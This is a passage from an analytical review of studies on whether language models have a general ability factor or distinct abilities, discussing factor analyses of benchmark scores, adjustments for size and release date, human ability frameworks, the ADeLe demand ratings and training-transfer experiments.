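Kearns examined the accuracy of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BBH (BIG-Bench Hard), which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between pairs of subtasks was 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between two tasks that involve recalling attributes from structured lists, and the lowest was 0.11, between the sports questions and the logic puzzles about liars.

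Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve for each subtask to predict accuracy from the logarithm of the parameter count, and correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell to 0.48. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance.

Size therefore explains part of the agreement between subtasks, but not most of it. In the individual curves, size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the subtask. If two subtasks had only size in common, their correlation would be the product of their correlations with size. That product could be at most about 0.52, which is lower than the observed average correlation.

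### The dominant factor and the transformed scores

Kearns draws a stronger conclusion from a set of five-factor models. With raw scores and no information about size, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks share, and the next for 16%. Kearns's own proposal, the structured capabilities model, differs in two ways. It lets each ability depend on the logarithm of parameter count, and it transforms the scores. Apart from a rescaling for each subtask, the transformation is

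B′ = log[(B − c) / (1 − B)]

where B is accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from guessing. In this version, three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusory proxy for size.

However, Kearns also fitted a version with transformed scores and no size term, and it gave almost the same factors.

| Scores | Size term | Share of common variance for the largest factors | RMSEA |
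|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Raw | Yes | Not reported | 0.089 |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

So the change seems to come mainly from the transformation. The size term hardly changed the factors. But it improved two indices that weigh fit against complexity, so size helps account for the scores.

It isn't clear why the transformation has this effect. Zhu found that converting scores to log-odds increased the first factor's share, and Kearns's transformation is similar but also subtracts the guessing rate. This subtraction magnifies small differences near chance. On a subtask with two answer options, going from 51% to 52% changes the transformed score about as much as going from 75% to 84%. With 250 questions, the standard error near 50% is about 3 percentage points, so the transformation may be magnifying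 noise among weak models.

The general factor may also persist as correlations among Kearns's factors, which can correlate with one another. Size explains 38% of the variance in the largest factor and 55% in the next, which alone would make the two correlate at about 0.46. As the four-benchmark example showed, the same data can be described with one dominant factor or with several correlated ones. Size explained only 47% of the variance in the original dominant factor, so that factor was not simply size.

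Kearns interprets the three factors as simple counting and parsing, reasoning with semantic intuition, and multi-step tracking. The factors differ in the model size at which performance starts to improve, and the third appears mostly in the largest models. They could therefore reflect levels of difficulty as much as kinds of ability. All 19 subtasks come from a benchmark usually labelled "reasoning", so the result provides little evidence about whether reasoning is separate from other abilities such as coding.

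### Predicting the missing subtask

Kearns also tested the abilities on subtasks that had played no part in estimating them. For each subtask in turn, the other 18 supplied the ability estimates. Kearns fitted the relationship between those estimates and the held-out subtask on the lowest-scoring 80% of models, then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error, on the transformed scale, was:

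- 1.156 for the structured capabilities model
- 1.473 for principal components, as in observational scaling laws
- 3.561 for parameter count alone

The difference between the first two errors was not significant (p = 0.637). That p-value is consistent with an unpaired test, although both methods predicted the same 19 subtasks. A paired test on the published errors gives a p-value of about 0.18, also not significant. One subtask, on ordering events in time, accounts for 70% of the difference. Without it, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99.

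The poor result for parameter count matters more here. Scores on the other subtasks predicted the missing score far better than model size did, however Kearns summarized them. If the variance shared across subtasks were only a proxy for size, those scores should have predicted little better than size did.

### What parameter count leaves out

The correlation of 0.48 that remains after controlling for parameter count doesn't reflect general ability alone, because models of the same size differ in many other ways. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads), so models of the same size still differ in compute if they were trained on different numbers of tokens.

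In the earlier example, suppose parameter counts vary over a hundredfold range and token counts vary independently over a tenfold range. The two unrelated skills now correlate at 0.63. Controlling for parameter count reduces the correlation to 0.25, but the correct value is zero.

Post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give useful answers, can have the same effect. The leaderboard scores every BBH subtask by which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability, so post-training that makes a model better at answering with letters could raise all 19 scores. Contamination, where test questions end up in the training data, could also raise them all. The subtasks were published together, so a model trained on questions from one was probably trained on questions from others.

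Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, include training data as well as size. They used 285 models from 170 families and 12 benchmarks from the two versions of the leaderboard. Each of a model's abilities is

θ = α + β₁ log(s) + β₂ log(t) + β₃ log(s) log(t)

where s is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. The term α belongs to the model's family and measures how much ability the family gets from a given size and amount of data. Benchmark scores then depend on the abilities through an S-shaped curve with a floor for guessing.

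The team chose four abilities using an index that balances fit against complexity. Because rotated abilities would fit equally well, the team fixed the axes in advance by requiring each of four benchmarks to depend on only one ability. The table gives the team's estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| Ability, named by its benchmark | Size (β₁) | Data (β₂) | Interaction (β₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
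| MATH | 0.432 (0.051) | 0.774 (0.086) | 0.026 (0.024) |
| IFEval | 0.190 (0.055) | 0.324 (0.088) | 0.154 (0.034) |
| HellaSwag | 0.840 (0.064) | 0.384 (0.076) | −0.039 (0.015) |
| BBH | 0.656 (0.107) | 0.445 (0.154) | 0.010 (0.050) |

The paper's recommended model sizes imply that s is in billions and t in trillions, so β₁ and β₂ describe a model with 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens. Doubling such a model's data is associated with a rise of 0.54 in the MATH ability, and doubling its size with a rise of 0.30, measured in standard deviations of the differences between families. For HellaSwag, the rise is larger for doubling size (0.58) than for doubling data (0.27).

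Cai and colleagues describe instruction following, the IFEval ability, as only weakly related to size and data, but because of the interaction term, this is true only for small models. For a model with 70 billion parameters, doubling the data is associated with a rise of 0.68 in the IFEval ability, slightly more than the 0.61 for MATH.

The contrast between MATH and HellaSwag is evidence that the two benchmarks measure different things, since a single ability would respond to size and data in one way. But the design can't show that this is a difference between mathematics and commonsense, because the team defined each ability by a benchmark. The strongest support for the mathematics label is that GSM8K, which could depend on any of the four abilities, depended strongly on the one defined by MATH. However, MMLU also depended strongly on that ability, and most MMLU subjects are not mathematics.

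The link between mathematics and data has another possible explanation. Developers often train all the models in a family on the same number of tokens, so token counts differ mainly between families. Families trained on more tokens tend to be newer, and may also have better data with more mathematics. The term α does not solve this problem, because the method assumes that α is unrelated to size and tokens. Cai and colleagues leave data mixture, synthetic data and post-training for future work.

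Even after this adjustment, families that were strong in one ability tended to be strong in others. The BBH ability correlated above 0.5 with both the MATH and HellaSwag abilities. A general ability could explain this, but so could some developers having better data overall.

### Hundreds of copies of one base model

Most models on the leaderboard are fine-tunes, which are existing base models that someone has trained further. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) identified the base model for 3,360 of the 4,576 entries. Their data include 332 entries based on Qwen2.5-14B alone.

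As Hardy and colleagues warned, such entries are far from independent. If the base model accounts for half of the variance in ability, those 332 entries provide about as much information about average ability as two independent models. Kearns reports that every correlation between subtasks was significant, even the one of 0.11, but the large sample consists mostly of related models.

Relatives can also shape the factors, and Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component shows that this can happen even without large numbers of copies.

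Comparing only fine-tunes of the same base model avoids much of the problem, because they share their size, architecture and original training data. Jin and colleagues extracted three principal components separately for each of the eight most common bases. For five of them, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the components covered almost the same space. The components for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B differed clearly from those of the other five. The team also hid some scores of Qwen2.5-14B fine-tunes and predicted them better from other fine-tunes of that base than from the whole leaderboard.

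A single set of components for the whole leaderboard therefore hides differences between base models. But the comparison covers only the components' directions, so it doesn't show how strong a general factor remains among models fine-tuned from the same base.

### A causal chain from general ability to mathematics

Jin and colleagues went on to ask whether some abilities cause others. Their method first finds, within each base, combinations of scores that vary independently of one another. It then searches for an ordering of the abilities that makes these combinations consistent across bases. It can recover causes from scores alone only under strong assumptions:

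- Benchmark scores are weighted sums of a few abilities, and the weights are the same for every base model.
- The abilities influence one another without loops, and the pattern of influence is the same for every base, although its strength can vary.
- Everything else that affects one ability is nearly independent of everything else that affects the others.

The researchers studied fine-tuned versions of four base models and found a chain of three abilities. General problem-solving influenced instruction following, which in turn influenced mathematics. General problem-solving correlated with BBH and MMLU-Pro, instruction following with IFEval, and mathematics with the hardest level of MATH.

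The independence assumption is the hardest to accept. A contributor with a better training recipe may improve both instruction following and mathematics, even if neither affects the other. The method allows for slight dependence, but a shared cause like this could look like a causal link between the two abilities.

Even if all its assumptions hold, the method cannot distinguish an ability from a mixture of that ability and earlier ones in the chain. The "mathematics" ability could therefore include some instruction following and general problem-solving.

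In a blog post about the work, Jin and colleagues report adding two smaller base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The instruction-following and mathematics abilities stayed much the same, but the general ability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following. The first link in the chain therefore depends on the choice of base models.

A fine-tuning experiment gives some further support for the link from instruction following to mathematics. After the team fine-tuned three models on about 500 of IFEval's instruction examples, the models scored higher on the hardest MATH problems. The researchers point out that such gains may come from better instruction following rather than better mathematical reasoning. If so, the MATH score partly measures instruction following, despite its label.

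### Removing release date

Newer models tend to be better at everything, so release date can produce a general factor, as size can. Krakauer fitted a straight-line trend over time to the scores of 19 models on each of five benchmarks. Release date alone explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. Scores rose by 9 points a year on MMLU and by 34 points a year on MATH.

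With these trends removed, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. A first component of 90% implies that the average for these five benchmarks was about 0.87 before the adjustment. The drop was therefore larger than the paper suggests, because Krakauer compares 0.71 with 0.82, the average for a different set of eight benchmarks. Parallel analysis still kept only one factor.

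Much of the variation that remains after removing the time trend could be due to size, because developers release small and large models at the same time. Krakauer's data include Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which Anthropic announced together. Removing the time trend subtracts the same amount from all three and leaves the largest ahead of the smallest on most benchmarks. Kearns's adjustment for size leaves an old and a new model of the same size as far apart as before.

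The adjustment did not change which benchmarks went together. GSM8K still paired with HumanEval (0.90) and MATH with GPQA Diamond (0.86), as in Krakauer's second component.

Krakauer also repeated the comparison between periods on all five benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among seven models from April to September 2024. Krakauer again attributes the decline to specialization and argues that release date cannot explain it because the periods are too short for much of a trend.

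That argument is weaker for the earlier period, which lasted about 13 months, long enough for MATH scores to rise by more than 30 points at the rates above. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, which leaves less room for models to differ on the easier benchmarks. Each period has seven models, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the change.

When Krakauer instead used four of the benchmarks and added models one by one to a growing pool, the first component always explained at least 90% of the variance. The older, weaker models stayed in the pool, which can hide specialization among current models.

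A better test would use open models with published sizes, training token counts and release dates, and adjust for all three at once. It would also treat each base model and its fine-tunes as one group when calculating uncertainty. If mathematics benchmarks still correlated more with each other than with coding benchmarks of similar difficulty, then model size, token count and release date would be unlikely to explain the difference. Post-training and contamination could still explain it, because developers rarely publish enough detail to adjust for them.

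## Human ability categories and ratings of what questions demand

Many names for model abilities, such as fluid reasoning and domain knowledge, come from the study of human abilities. The main source is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which combines the work of the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It puts general ability at the top, broad abilities below it, and many narrow skills below those. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing.

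Carroll based his part of the theory on a survey of factor analyses of human test scores, so its categories summarize which scores rise and fall together in people. Language models' scores may not follow the same pattern. Ilić and Gignac took their four abilities from this theory, and their planned structure failed.

Han, 九門 and 谷中 (2026) later tested 88 open models on a larger set of 54 tasks in *LLMの知能は人間と同様の構造を持つか* (roughly, "Does the intelligence of language models have the same structure as that of humans?"). Most of the tasks came from AGIEval, a collection of human exams, and BBH. They sorted the tasks into four Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities and, separately, into four levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education (remembering, understanding, applying and analyzing). For comparison, they also derived a grouping from the scores. Each cell gives the CFI followed by the RMSEA.

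| Grouping | All tasks | AGIEval only | BBH only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattell-Horn-Carroll | 0.46, 0.22 | 0.74, 0.26 | 0.64, 0.24 |
| Bloom | 0.46, 0.24 | 0.98, 0.14 | 0.49, 0.25 |
| Derived from the scores | 0.76, 0.15 | 0.86, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.19 |

Neither human scheme comes close to fitting all the tasks. The grouping derived from the scores doesn't fit well either, so part of the problem is the data. Han and colleagues had few models relative to the number of tasks, and found many subtasks that the models could not solve at all.

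Bloom's good CFI on AGIEval is weaker evidence for that scheme than it seems. The researchers' lists place only nine of AGIEval's 21 tasks under Bloom's levels, and all nine are in English. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll grouping has to fit all 21, including many Chinese exams. Models differ in how well they know Chinese, which could produce correlations that neither scheme predicts.

Han and colleagues also made some debatable choices when matching tasks to abilities. They put the coding benchmark HumanEval under domain knowledge and an alphabetical word-sorting task under reading. A poor fit could therefore mean either that the theory doesn't apply to models or that these tasks don't measure the abilities they were assigned to.

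### Measurement invariance

A person and a model with the same score on a human test may still differ in the ability it measures. Comparing them fairly requires measurement invariance, which means that the test's items relate to the ability in the same way in both groups. *Position* (2025), which argues against using human tests on AI, explains the idea with a personality test. In the usual notation, the score on item i is

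xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢf + eᵢ

where f is the ability or trait, λᵢ the loading, τᵢ the score expected when f is zero, and eᵢ noise. Strong invariance requires τ and λ to be the same for people and models. Metric invariance, a weaker form, requires only the same λ.

Suppose the expected score is 10 + 5f for people and 15 + 5f for models, where f is ability. A score of 25 then means f = 3 for a person but f = 2 for a model, so equal scores don't mean equal ability. A five-point gap within either group still means a one-unit difference in ability, because the loading is 5 for both. If the loading for models were 2, a five-point gap would mean 2.5 units for models but one unit for people.

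Educational researchers test each question for this problem by matching test-takers from two groups by their scores on the other questions, then checking whether one group does better on the question being tested. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken. They ran six chatbots 20 times each and treated the results as 120 examinees.

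The two groups had similar average scores, about 71% for students and 76% for chatbots, but they did well on different questions. On question 16, 43% of students and 92% of chatbot runs were correct. On question 22, the figures were 66% and 24%. A method based on logistic regression flagged ten of the 22 questions as working differently in the two groups. It also flagged ten of the 40 questions on the quantitative section of a university entrance exam.

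Those flags are less certain than they seem, because 20 runs of one chatbot are not 20 independent examinees. Six chatbots also can't represent language models in general. But the chemistry scores still show that a chatbot with the same total score as a student doesn't necessarily have the same knowledge of chemistry.

### Human test groups in 54 models

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested human categories on a wider range of psychological tasks. It gave text versions of 13 tasks to 54 open models from 23 families and compared the results with published human data. The tasks fall into five groups: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition (judging one's own knowledge).

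Several tasks clearly worked differently for models than for people. In one memory test, people hear a list of 16 words five times, and they recalled about seven words after the first round and about 1.5 more after each later round. Because the list stayed visible in their input, models recalled 13.5 words in the first round and then got slightly worse. The test therefore can't measure learning in models, as it partly does in people.

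A wagering task had a similar problem. Models judged whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar, then bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet, including Gemma 3 27B, which judged 87% of the strings correctly. When Hou and colleagues labelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, most of the 51 models they retested kept choosing the same letter nearly every time. Their bets mostly reflected a preference for a label and were weak evidence of confidence.

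The researchers then tested whether the five groups helped predict a model's score on a task. They left out one model family at a time and predicted its scores from the main component of the other 12 tasks. Adding the scores on other tasks in the same group reduced the error by 3.0%, with a 95% interval from −5.9% to 6.0%. They compared this reduction with the results from every other way of dividing the 13 tasks into groups of the same sizes. Of the 600,600 divisions, about 15% did at least as well as the psychological one.

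A weak test could also produce such a result, so Hou and colleagues tried theirs on simulated data. They created 100 tables of scores with grouping about as strong as in a human sample of 345 people. In 97 of them, no more than 5% of random divisions did as well as the true one. The comparison with random divisions would therefore probably have detected grouping as strong as that in the human sample, although the improvement in prediction was clearly above zero in only 26 tables.

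The direct comparison with people is less decisive. In the human sample, which covered five of the tasks, correlations between tasks in the same group were 0.16 higher on average than correlations between tasks in different groups. In models, they were 0.02 lower. The interval for the difference between people and models includes zero, running from −0.10 to 0.37. Two working-memory tasks, repeating digits and spotting a letter that matches the one two or three steps earlier, correlated at 0.32 in people and 0.08 in models.

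Both working-memory tasks left the earlier material in view, so they may not have required the models to remember anything. Nobody tested people on the text versions to see whether the rewording alone breaks up the groups. The results are good evidence against using these task names for model abilities, but a better test might still find a working-memory ability in models.

### People and models on four axes

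The four-axis version of the Epoch Capabilities Index puts people and models in the same analysis. It includes nine human tiers, from average humans to committees of experts. Its formula for the expected score on a benchmark is

g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)))

where g is the score from guessing, d the benchmark's difficulty, each θ a test-taker's ability on one axis, and each λ the benchmark's loading on that axis. The loadings can't be negative, and strength on one axis can make up for weakness on another.

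The formula gives each benchmark one difficulty and one set of loadings for both people and models, so it assumes measurement invariance between the two groups. It can't show whether people and models use the same ability to solve ARC-AGI puzzles. If they use different abilities, the formula can only represent the difference as a higher or lower position on the "fluid intelligence" axis.

The axes depend partly on the builders' assumptions about human tiers and model families. With three axes instead of four, repeated runs produced different axes even when every assumption was kept.

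Four axes predicted left-out scores much better than one, by about 1,000 points with a standard error of 33, presumably on a log-probability scale. The ordering assumptions added only about 107 points to the four-axis version. Part of the improvement over one axis probably comes from including people, because the one-axis version in this comparison also had to fit puzzles that people find easy and models find hard. The ordinary one-axis index excludes eight such benchmarks. The improvement is therefore stronger evidence that people and models don't fit on one scale than that models alone need four axes.

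The positions of the human tiers remain uncertain even with the axes fixed. In six of the ten final runs, the best models have probably passed average humans on fluid intelligence, but in the other four they haven't. The two sets of runs fit the scores equally well, so the data don't show which is right.

### Rating the questions

Researchers can also rate how much of each ability a question requires and then see which questions a model fails, rather than inferring abilities from correlations between scores. The best-known system of this kind is ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels). The ADeLe Team released it as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. The method has four steps.

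1. Experts define 18 scales, drawing on theories of human cognition. They include logical and quantitative reasoning, comprehension, attention, social cognition and five areas of knowledge. One scale, volume, measures roughly how long the task would take a person. A written rubric for each scale explains what each level requires, starting from 0 for no demand.
2. A language model applies the rubrics to every question, which gives each question a list of 18 levels.
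3. For each model and scale, the team plots the probability of success at each level. The curve usually falls as the demand rises, and the level at which the model passes half the questions serves as its ability on that scale.
4. A predictor for each model uses a question's demands to estimate whether the model will answer it correctly.

For example, a question might read, "A shop cuts the price of a coat by 20%, then raises the new price by 20%. The coat now costs £48. What did it cost originally?" The two changes multiply the price by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so the original price was £48 ÷ 0.96 = £50. The levels in the table are invented to show how a rater might apply the scales.

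| Scale | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | Reversing two percentage changes |
| Logical reasoning | 2 | The second change applies to the new price |
| Knowledge of formal sciences | 2 | School algebra |
| Everyday knowledge | 1 | How shop prices work |
| Comprehension | 1 | Short, plain sentences |
| Attention | 0 | Nothing to search for |
| Social cognition, natural sciences | 0 | Not needed |

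Suppose that a model's ability is 3.5 on quantitative reasoning and 2.5 on attention, and that both curves follow the item-response formula with a slope of 1.5. Its quantitative curve gives a 90% chance of success at level 2. If the £48 price appears only in a long catalogue, the attention demand rises to 4 and the arithmetic stays the same. The attention curve then gives a 10% chance of success. Both versions could appear in a mathematics benchmark, but a failure on the second would be little evidence of weak mathematical ability.

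The curves can mislead if demands tend to rise together. A model might be excellent at calculation but weak at chemistry. If most of the difficult calculations in the question set are about chemistry, its quantitative curve will fall too early. The ADeLe Team says it controls for other demands. Some curves are also based on little data. Social cognition has 343 questions, compared with about 7,000 for knowledge of applied sciences.

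### Predictions and benchmark names

The team tested the predictions on 15 models, from the old Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. It measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the predictor ranks a question the model answered correctly above one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | New questions from familiar tasks | Questions from unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
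| GPT-4o | 0.882 | 0.851 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.870 | 0.843 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.853 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.781 | 0.732 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.825 | 0.797 |

The predictions get only slightly worse on unfamiliar tasks, which is good evidence that the ratings capture something general about what makes questions hard. The preprint also reports that these predictions are better than those from methods that use the text of the questions directly, especially on new tasks.

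The ADeLe Team also used the ratings to check what 14 benchmarks measure. For each benchmark, the team listed the abilities that the designers claim to test and the abilities that the benchmark measures according to the ratings. The published overlap percentages match the number of abilities on both lists divided by the number on at least one. SciBench, a set of science problems, had the highest overlap at 40%, with two of five abilities on both lists. Omni-Math reached 33% and MMLU-Pro 17%. Nine benchmarks scored zero, including the LSAT, the SAT and one called "Reasoning".

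These percentages are strict, since a benchmark that measured the one ability its designers claimed and three others would get only 25%. A benchmark can also get zero even if its questions require reasoning. If every question required the same level of logic, no model could pass without logic, but differences in scores would have to come from something else. The zeros are still a serious problem for the benchmarks' names, because they mean that the benchmarks measured none of the abilities their designers claimed.

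### Ratings or factors

The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis needs a stable population and a wide range of tests, and that AI evaluation has neither. An ability that every current model has, or that none has, produces no factor. The team blames changing populations and narrow tests for the disagreement over the number of factors.

This criticism is fair, and the exploratory analyses described earlier support it, but ADeLe avoids part of the problem. Its curve for one model uses only that model's answers, so an ability that all models share at level 4 would appear as curves that all fall near level 4. The Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, estimates all models together, so adding models or benchmarks can change the scale.

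The team also argues, less convincingly, that it is inconsistent to say models have only one to three abilities and to call their performance "jagged", meaning strong on some tasks and surprisingly weak on others. Both can be true because a factor describes differences between models. If all models are excellent at law exams and poor at reading clocks, they are jagged compared with people, but one factor could still explain every difference among the models.

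Rating scales also have a weakness, because people choose which abilities they cover. *Beyond Scores* (2026) describes a more detailed system that divides chemistry into more than 40 abilities. One is "Conceptual Understanding", which it defines as explaining chemical principles and relationships, and another is "Conceptual Interpretation", which it defines as interpreting conceptual relationships in chemical systems. These could easily be the same ability under two names, and a rater can score both without discovering that.

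Ratings could predict success even if models had only one ability, so good predictions don't solve this problem. Quantitative and knowledge demands might each make a question harder, while the order of difficulty stayed the same for every model. The invented pass rates below are for two models, A and B, of equal overall strength.

| Demands of the question | One ability: A, B | Separate abilities: A, B |
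|---|---|---|
| Both low | 95%, 95% | 95%, 95% |
| High quantitative, low knowledge | 70%, 70% | 88%, 52% |
| Low quantitative, high knowledge | 70%, 70% | 52%, 88% |
| Both high | 30%, 30% | 48%, 48% |

In both worlds, each model's success falls as either demand rises, so a predictor built for one model would work well. The models fail different questions only in the second world. The AUROC figures don't distinguish the two worlds, because the team calculated them for one model at a time. The team's finding that 18 scales predict better than volume alone doesn't distinguish them either, because several features of a question can add to a single kind of difficulty.

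The ADeLe team writes that the initial choice of scales is "not that relevant", as long as researchers build predictive models and select the scales that matter for each model and set of tasks. That is reasonable if the aim is prediction. But if several sets of scales predict about equally well, as several rotations of the same factors do, predictive accuracy is no reason to prefer one set's names over another's.

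A stronger test would compare models with each other. Researchers could first predict each answer from the model's overall strength and the question's overall difficulty, then check whether adding the model's profile on the 18 scales improves the prediction. As a control, similar to Hou and colleagues' random groups, they could swap profiles between models of similar strength. If swapping made the predictions no worse, the scales would describe the questions but not distinct abilities of the models. Rewriting questions to change one demand at a time, as in the coat example, would show whether the models that fail are the ones with low scores on that demand.

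## Experiments that change one ability and measure the others

Researchers can also change the model instead of rewriting the questions. They can train it on one subject, leave a subject out of its training, or disable some of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and then see which scores change. Correlations between scores across existing models can't replace these experiments, because different mechanisms can produce the same correlations.

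### Four explanations of a general factor

Spearman explained the correlations between test scores by a common cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares this to a set of mediocre thermometers, whose readings agree because they all respond to temperature. A factor can instead be like an economic index, which summarizes many quantities without causing them.

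The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed an alternative in 1916. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes his "bonds" model, in which each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and tests correlate because their samples overlap. If two tests each draw on a random 60 of 90 unrelated processes, they share 40 on average and correlate at about 0.67.

Van der Maas and colleagues developed a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities help one another grow. Vocabulary helps reasoning, for instance, and reasoning helps a child learn new words. In the simplest version, each ability ends up at

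xᵢ = Kᵢ + c × (sum of the other abilities)

where Kᵢ is the level ability i would reach alone and c is the strength of the help. With four abilities, c = 0.2 and unrelated values of K, every pair of abilities correlates at 0.67. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that this model and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same covariances, so no factor analysis could tell them apart.

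For language models, a fourth explanation is that developers work on every ability at once, which Epoch AI calls the "contingent" world. Its "deep" world corresponds to a common cause. The four explanations differ in what should happen when somebody trains only one ability. The table assumes a correlation of 0.67 in every case.

| Explanation | Gain on another test per point gained on the trained one |
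|---|---|
| One common ability, which the training raises | 1 |
| Overlapping samples of small processes | 0.67 |
| Abilities that help one another | 0.33 |
| Developers who improve everything | 0 |

These figures are idealized. Training could also teach a model the quirks of one test, and then the other scores would not change even if a common ability existed.

Epoch AI cites AlphaGo as an example of the contingent world because it was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early language models looked more like the deep world, because they were trained to predict ordinary web text and beat specialized systems on many language tasks. Developers now spend heavily on training data for particular industries. They would need to do this in the contingent world, but Epoch AI notes that they might do it even if such training generalizes very well.

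### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the model Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct.

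| Benchmark | Before training | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods raised AIME scores by about 40 points, but coding and instruction following rose under one method and fell under the other. We would not expect this in either world. The effect on other benchmarks depended on how the model learned mathematics as well as how much it improved. Tests of over 20 publicly available reasoning models showed the same pattern, and RL-trained models kept or improved their other skills more often.

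Huan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning does more damage than RL because it shifts the model's internal representations further. On mathematics questions, the average shift was 19.2 after fine-tuning and 8.5 after RL. But on the non-reasoning tasks, where the scores differed most, the shifts were almost equal (38.2 and 36.9).

A follow-up casts doubt on how general the benefits of RL are. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics problems from the same collection. The table gives the change in each score in percentage points.

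| Benchmark | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | +11.2 | +4.4 |
| ACPBench | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| ToolUse | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | −7.7 | −1.2 |

On eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, one model improved after mathematics training and the other got worse. Planning, for example, improved in only one of them. The comparison is imperfect because Gemma had already been through instruction training and improved only slightly at mathematics. Its other changes may therefore have little to do with mathematics.

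The two studies also report different results for Qwen. After RL, its IFEval score rose by 0.8 points in the first study but fell by 6.6 in the second, and its HaluEval score rose by 5.0 in the first but fell by 6.7 in the second. Before RL, the same model scored 10.7 on ACPBench in one study and 54.3 in the other, so most of the 55-point gain in the first table probably reflects how the researchers ran the test.

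Cheng and colleagues then added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's 48,000 mathematics problems. Compared with mathematics alone, this raised scores by only 1.4 points on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, but by 13.1 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics benchmark. Based on these gains, the added problems might well have been labelled "mathematics".

To see what RL had changed in Qwen, the team compared 16 of its solutions to each of 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the original model used three strategies and the trained model used binary search every time. The team theorises that RL makes a model favour strategies that worked in training, so its performance improves on other tasks that suit those strategies and gets worse on tasks that need different ones. If this is right, strategies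 are what transfer between tasks, and they need not follow task labels.

### Training on other subjects

Experiments with more subjects give conflicting results about which ones transfer. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) applied RL to models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using 3,000 problems from one of six subjects at a time. Performance in mathematics, coding and science improved after training on other subjects. Improvement on logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation" (predicting what a program will output) mostly required training on the same subject.

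The researchers suggest that models see a lot of mathematics, code and science in their original training, and that RL on almost anything brings out what they already know. They cite earlier work in which random or even incorrect rewards raised mathematics scores. A gain in mathematics after training on logic is therefore weak evidence that the two share an ability. The difficulty of the training problems also affected scores. Replacing a mixed set of mathematics problems with a harder set raised AIME 2024 scores from 15.8 to 21.7 but lowered HumanEval coding scores from 82.3 to 73.1.

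Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, ran a similar experiment with smaller models and 1,000 problems per subject. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, and training on mathematics raised them by 5.0. The researchers also compared the directions in which training on each subject changed the model's weights. The directions for mathematics and coding had little in common with those for the other subjects, and least with each other, which would be surprising if both train a shared reasoning ability.

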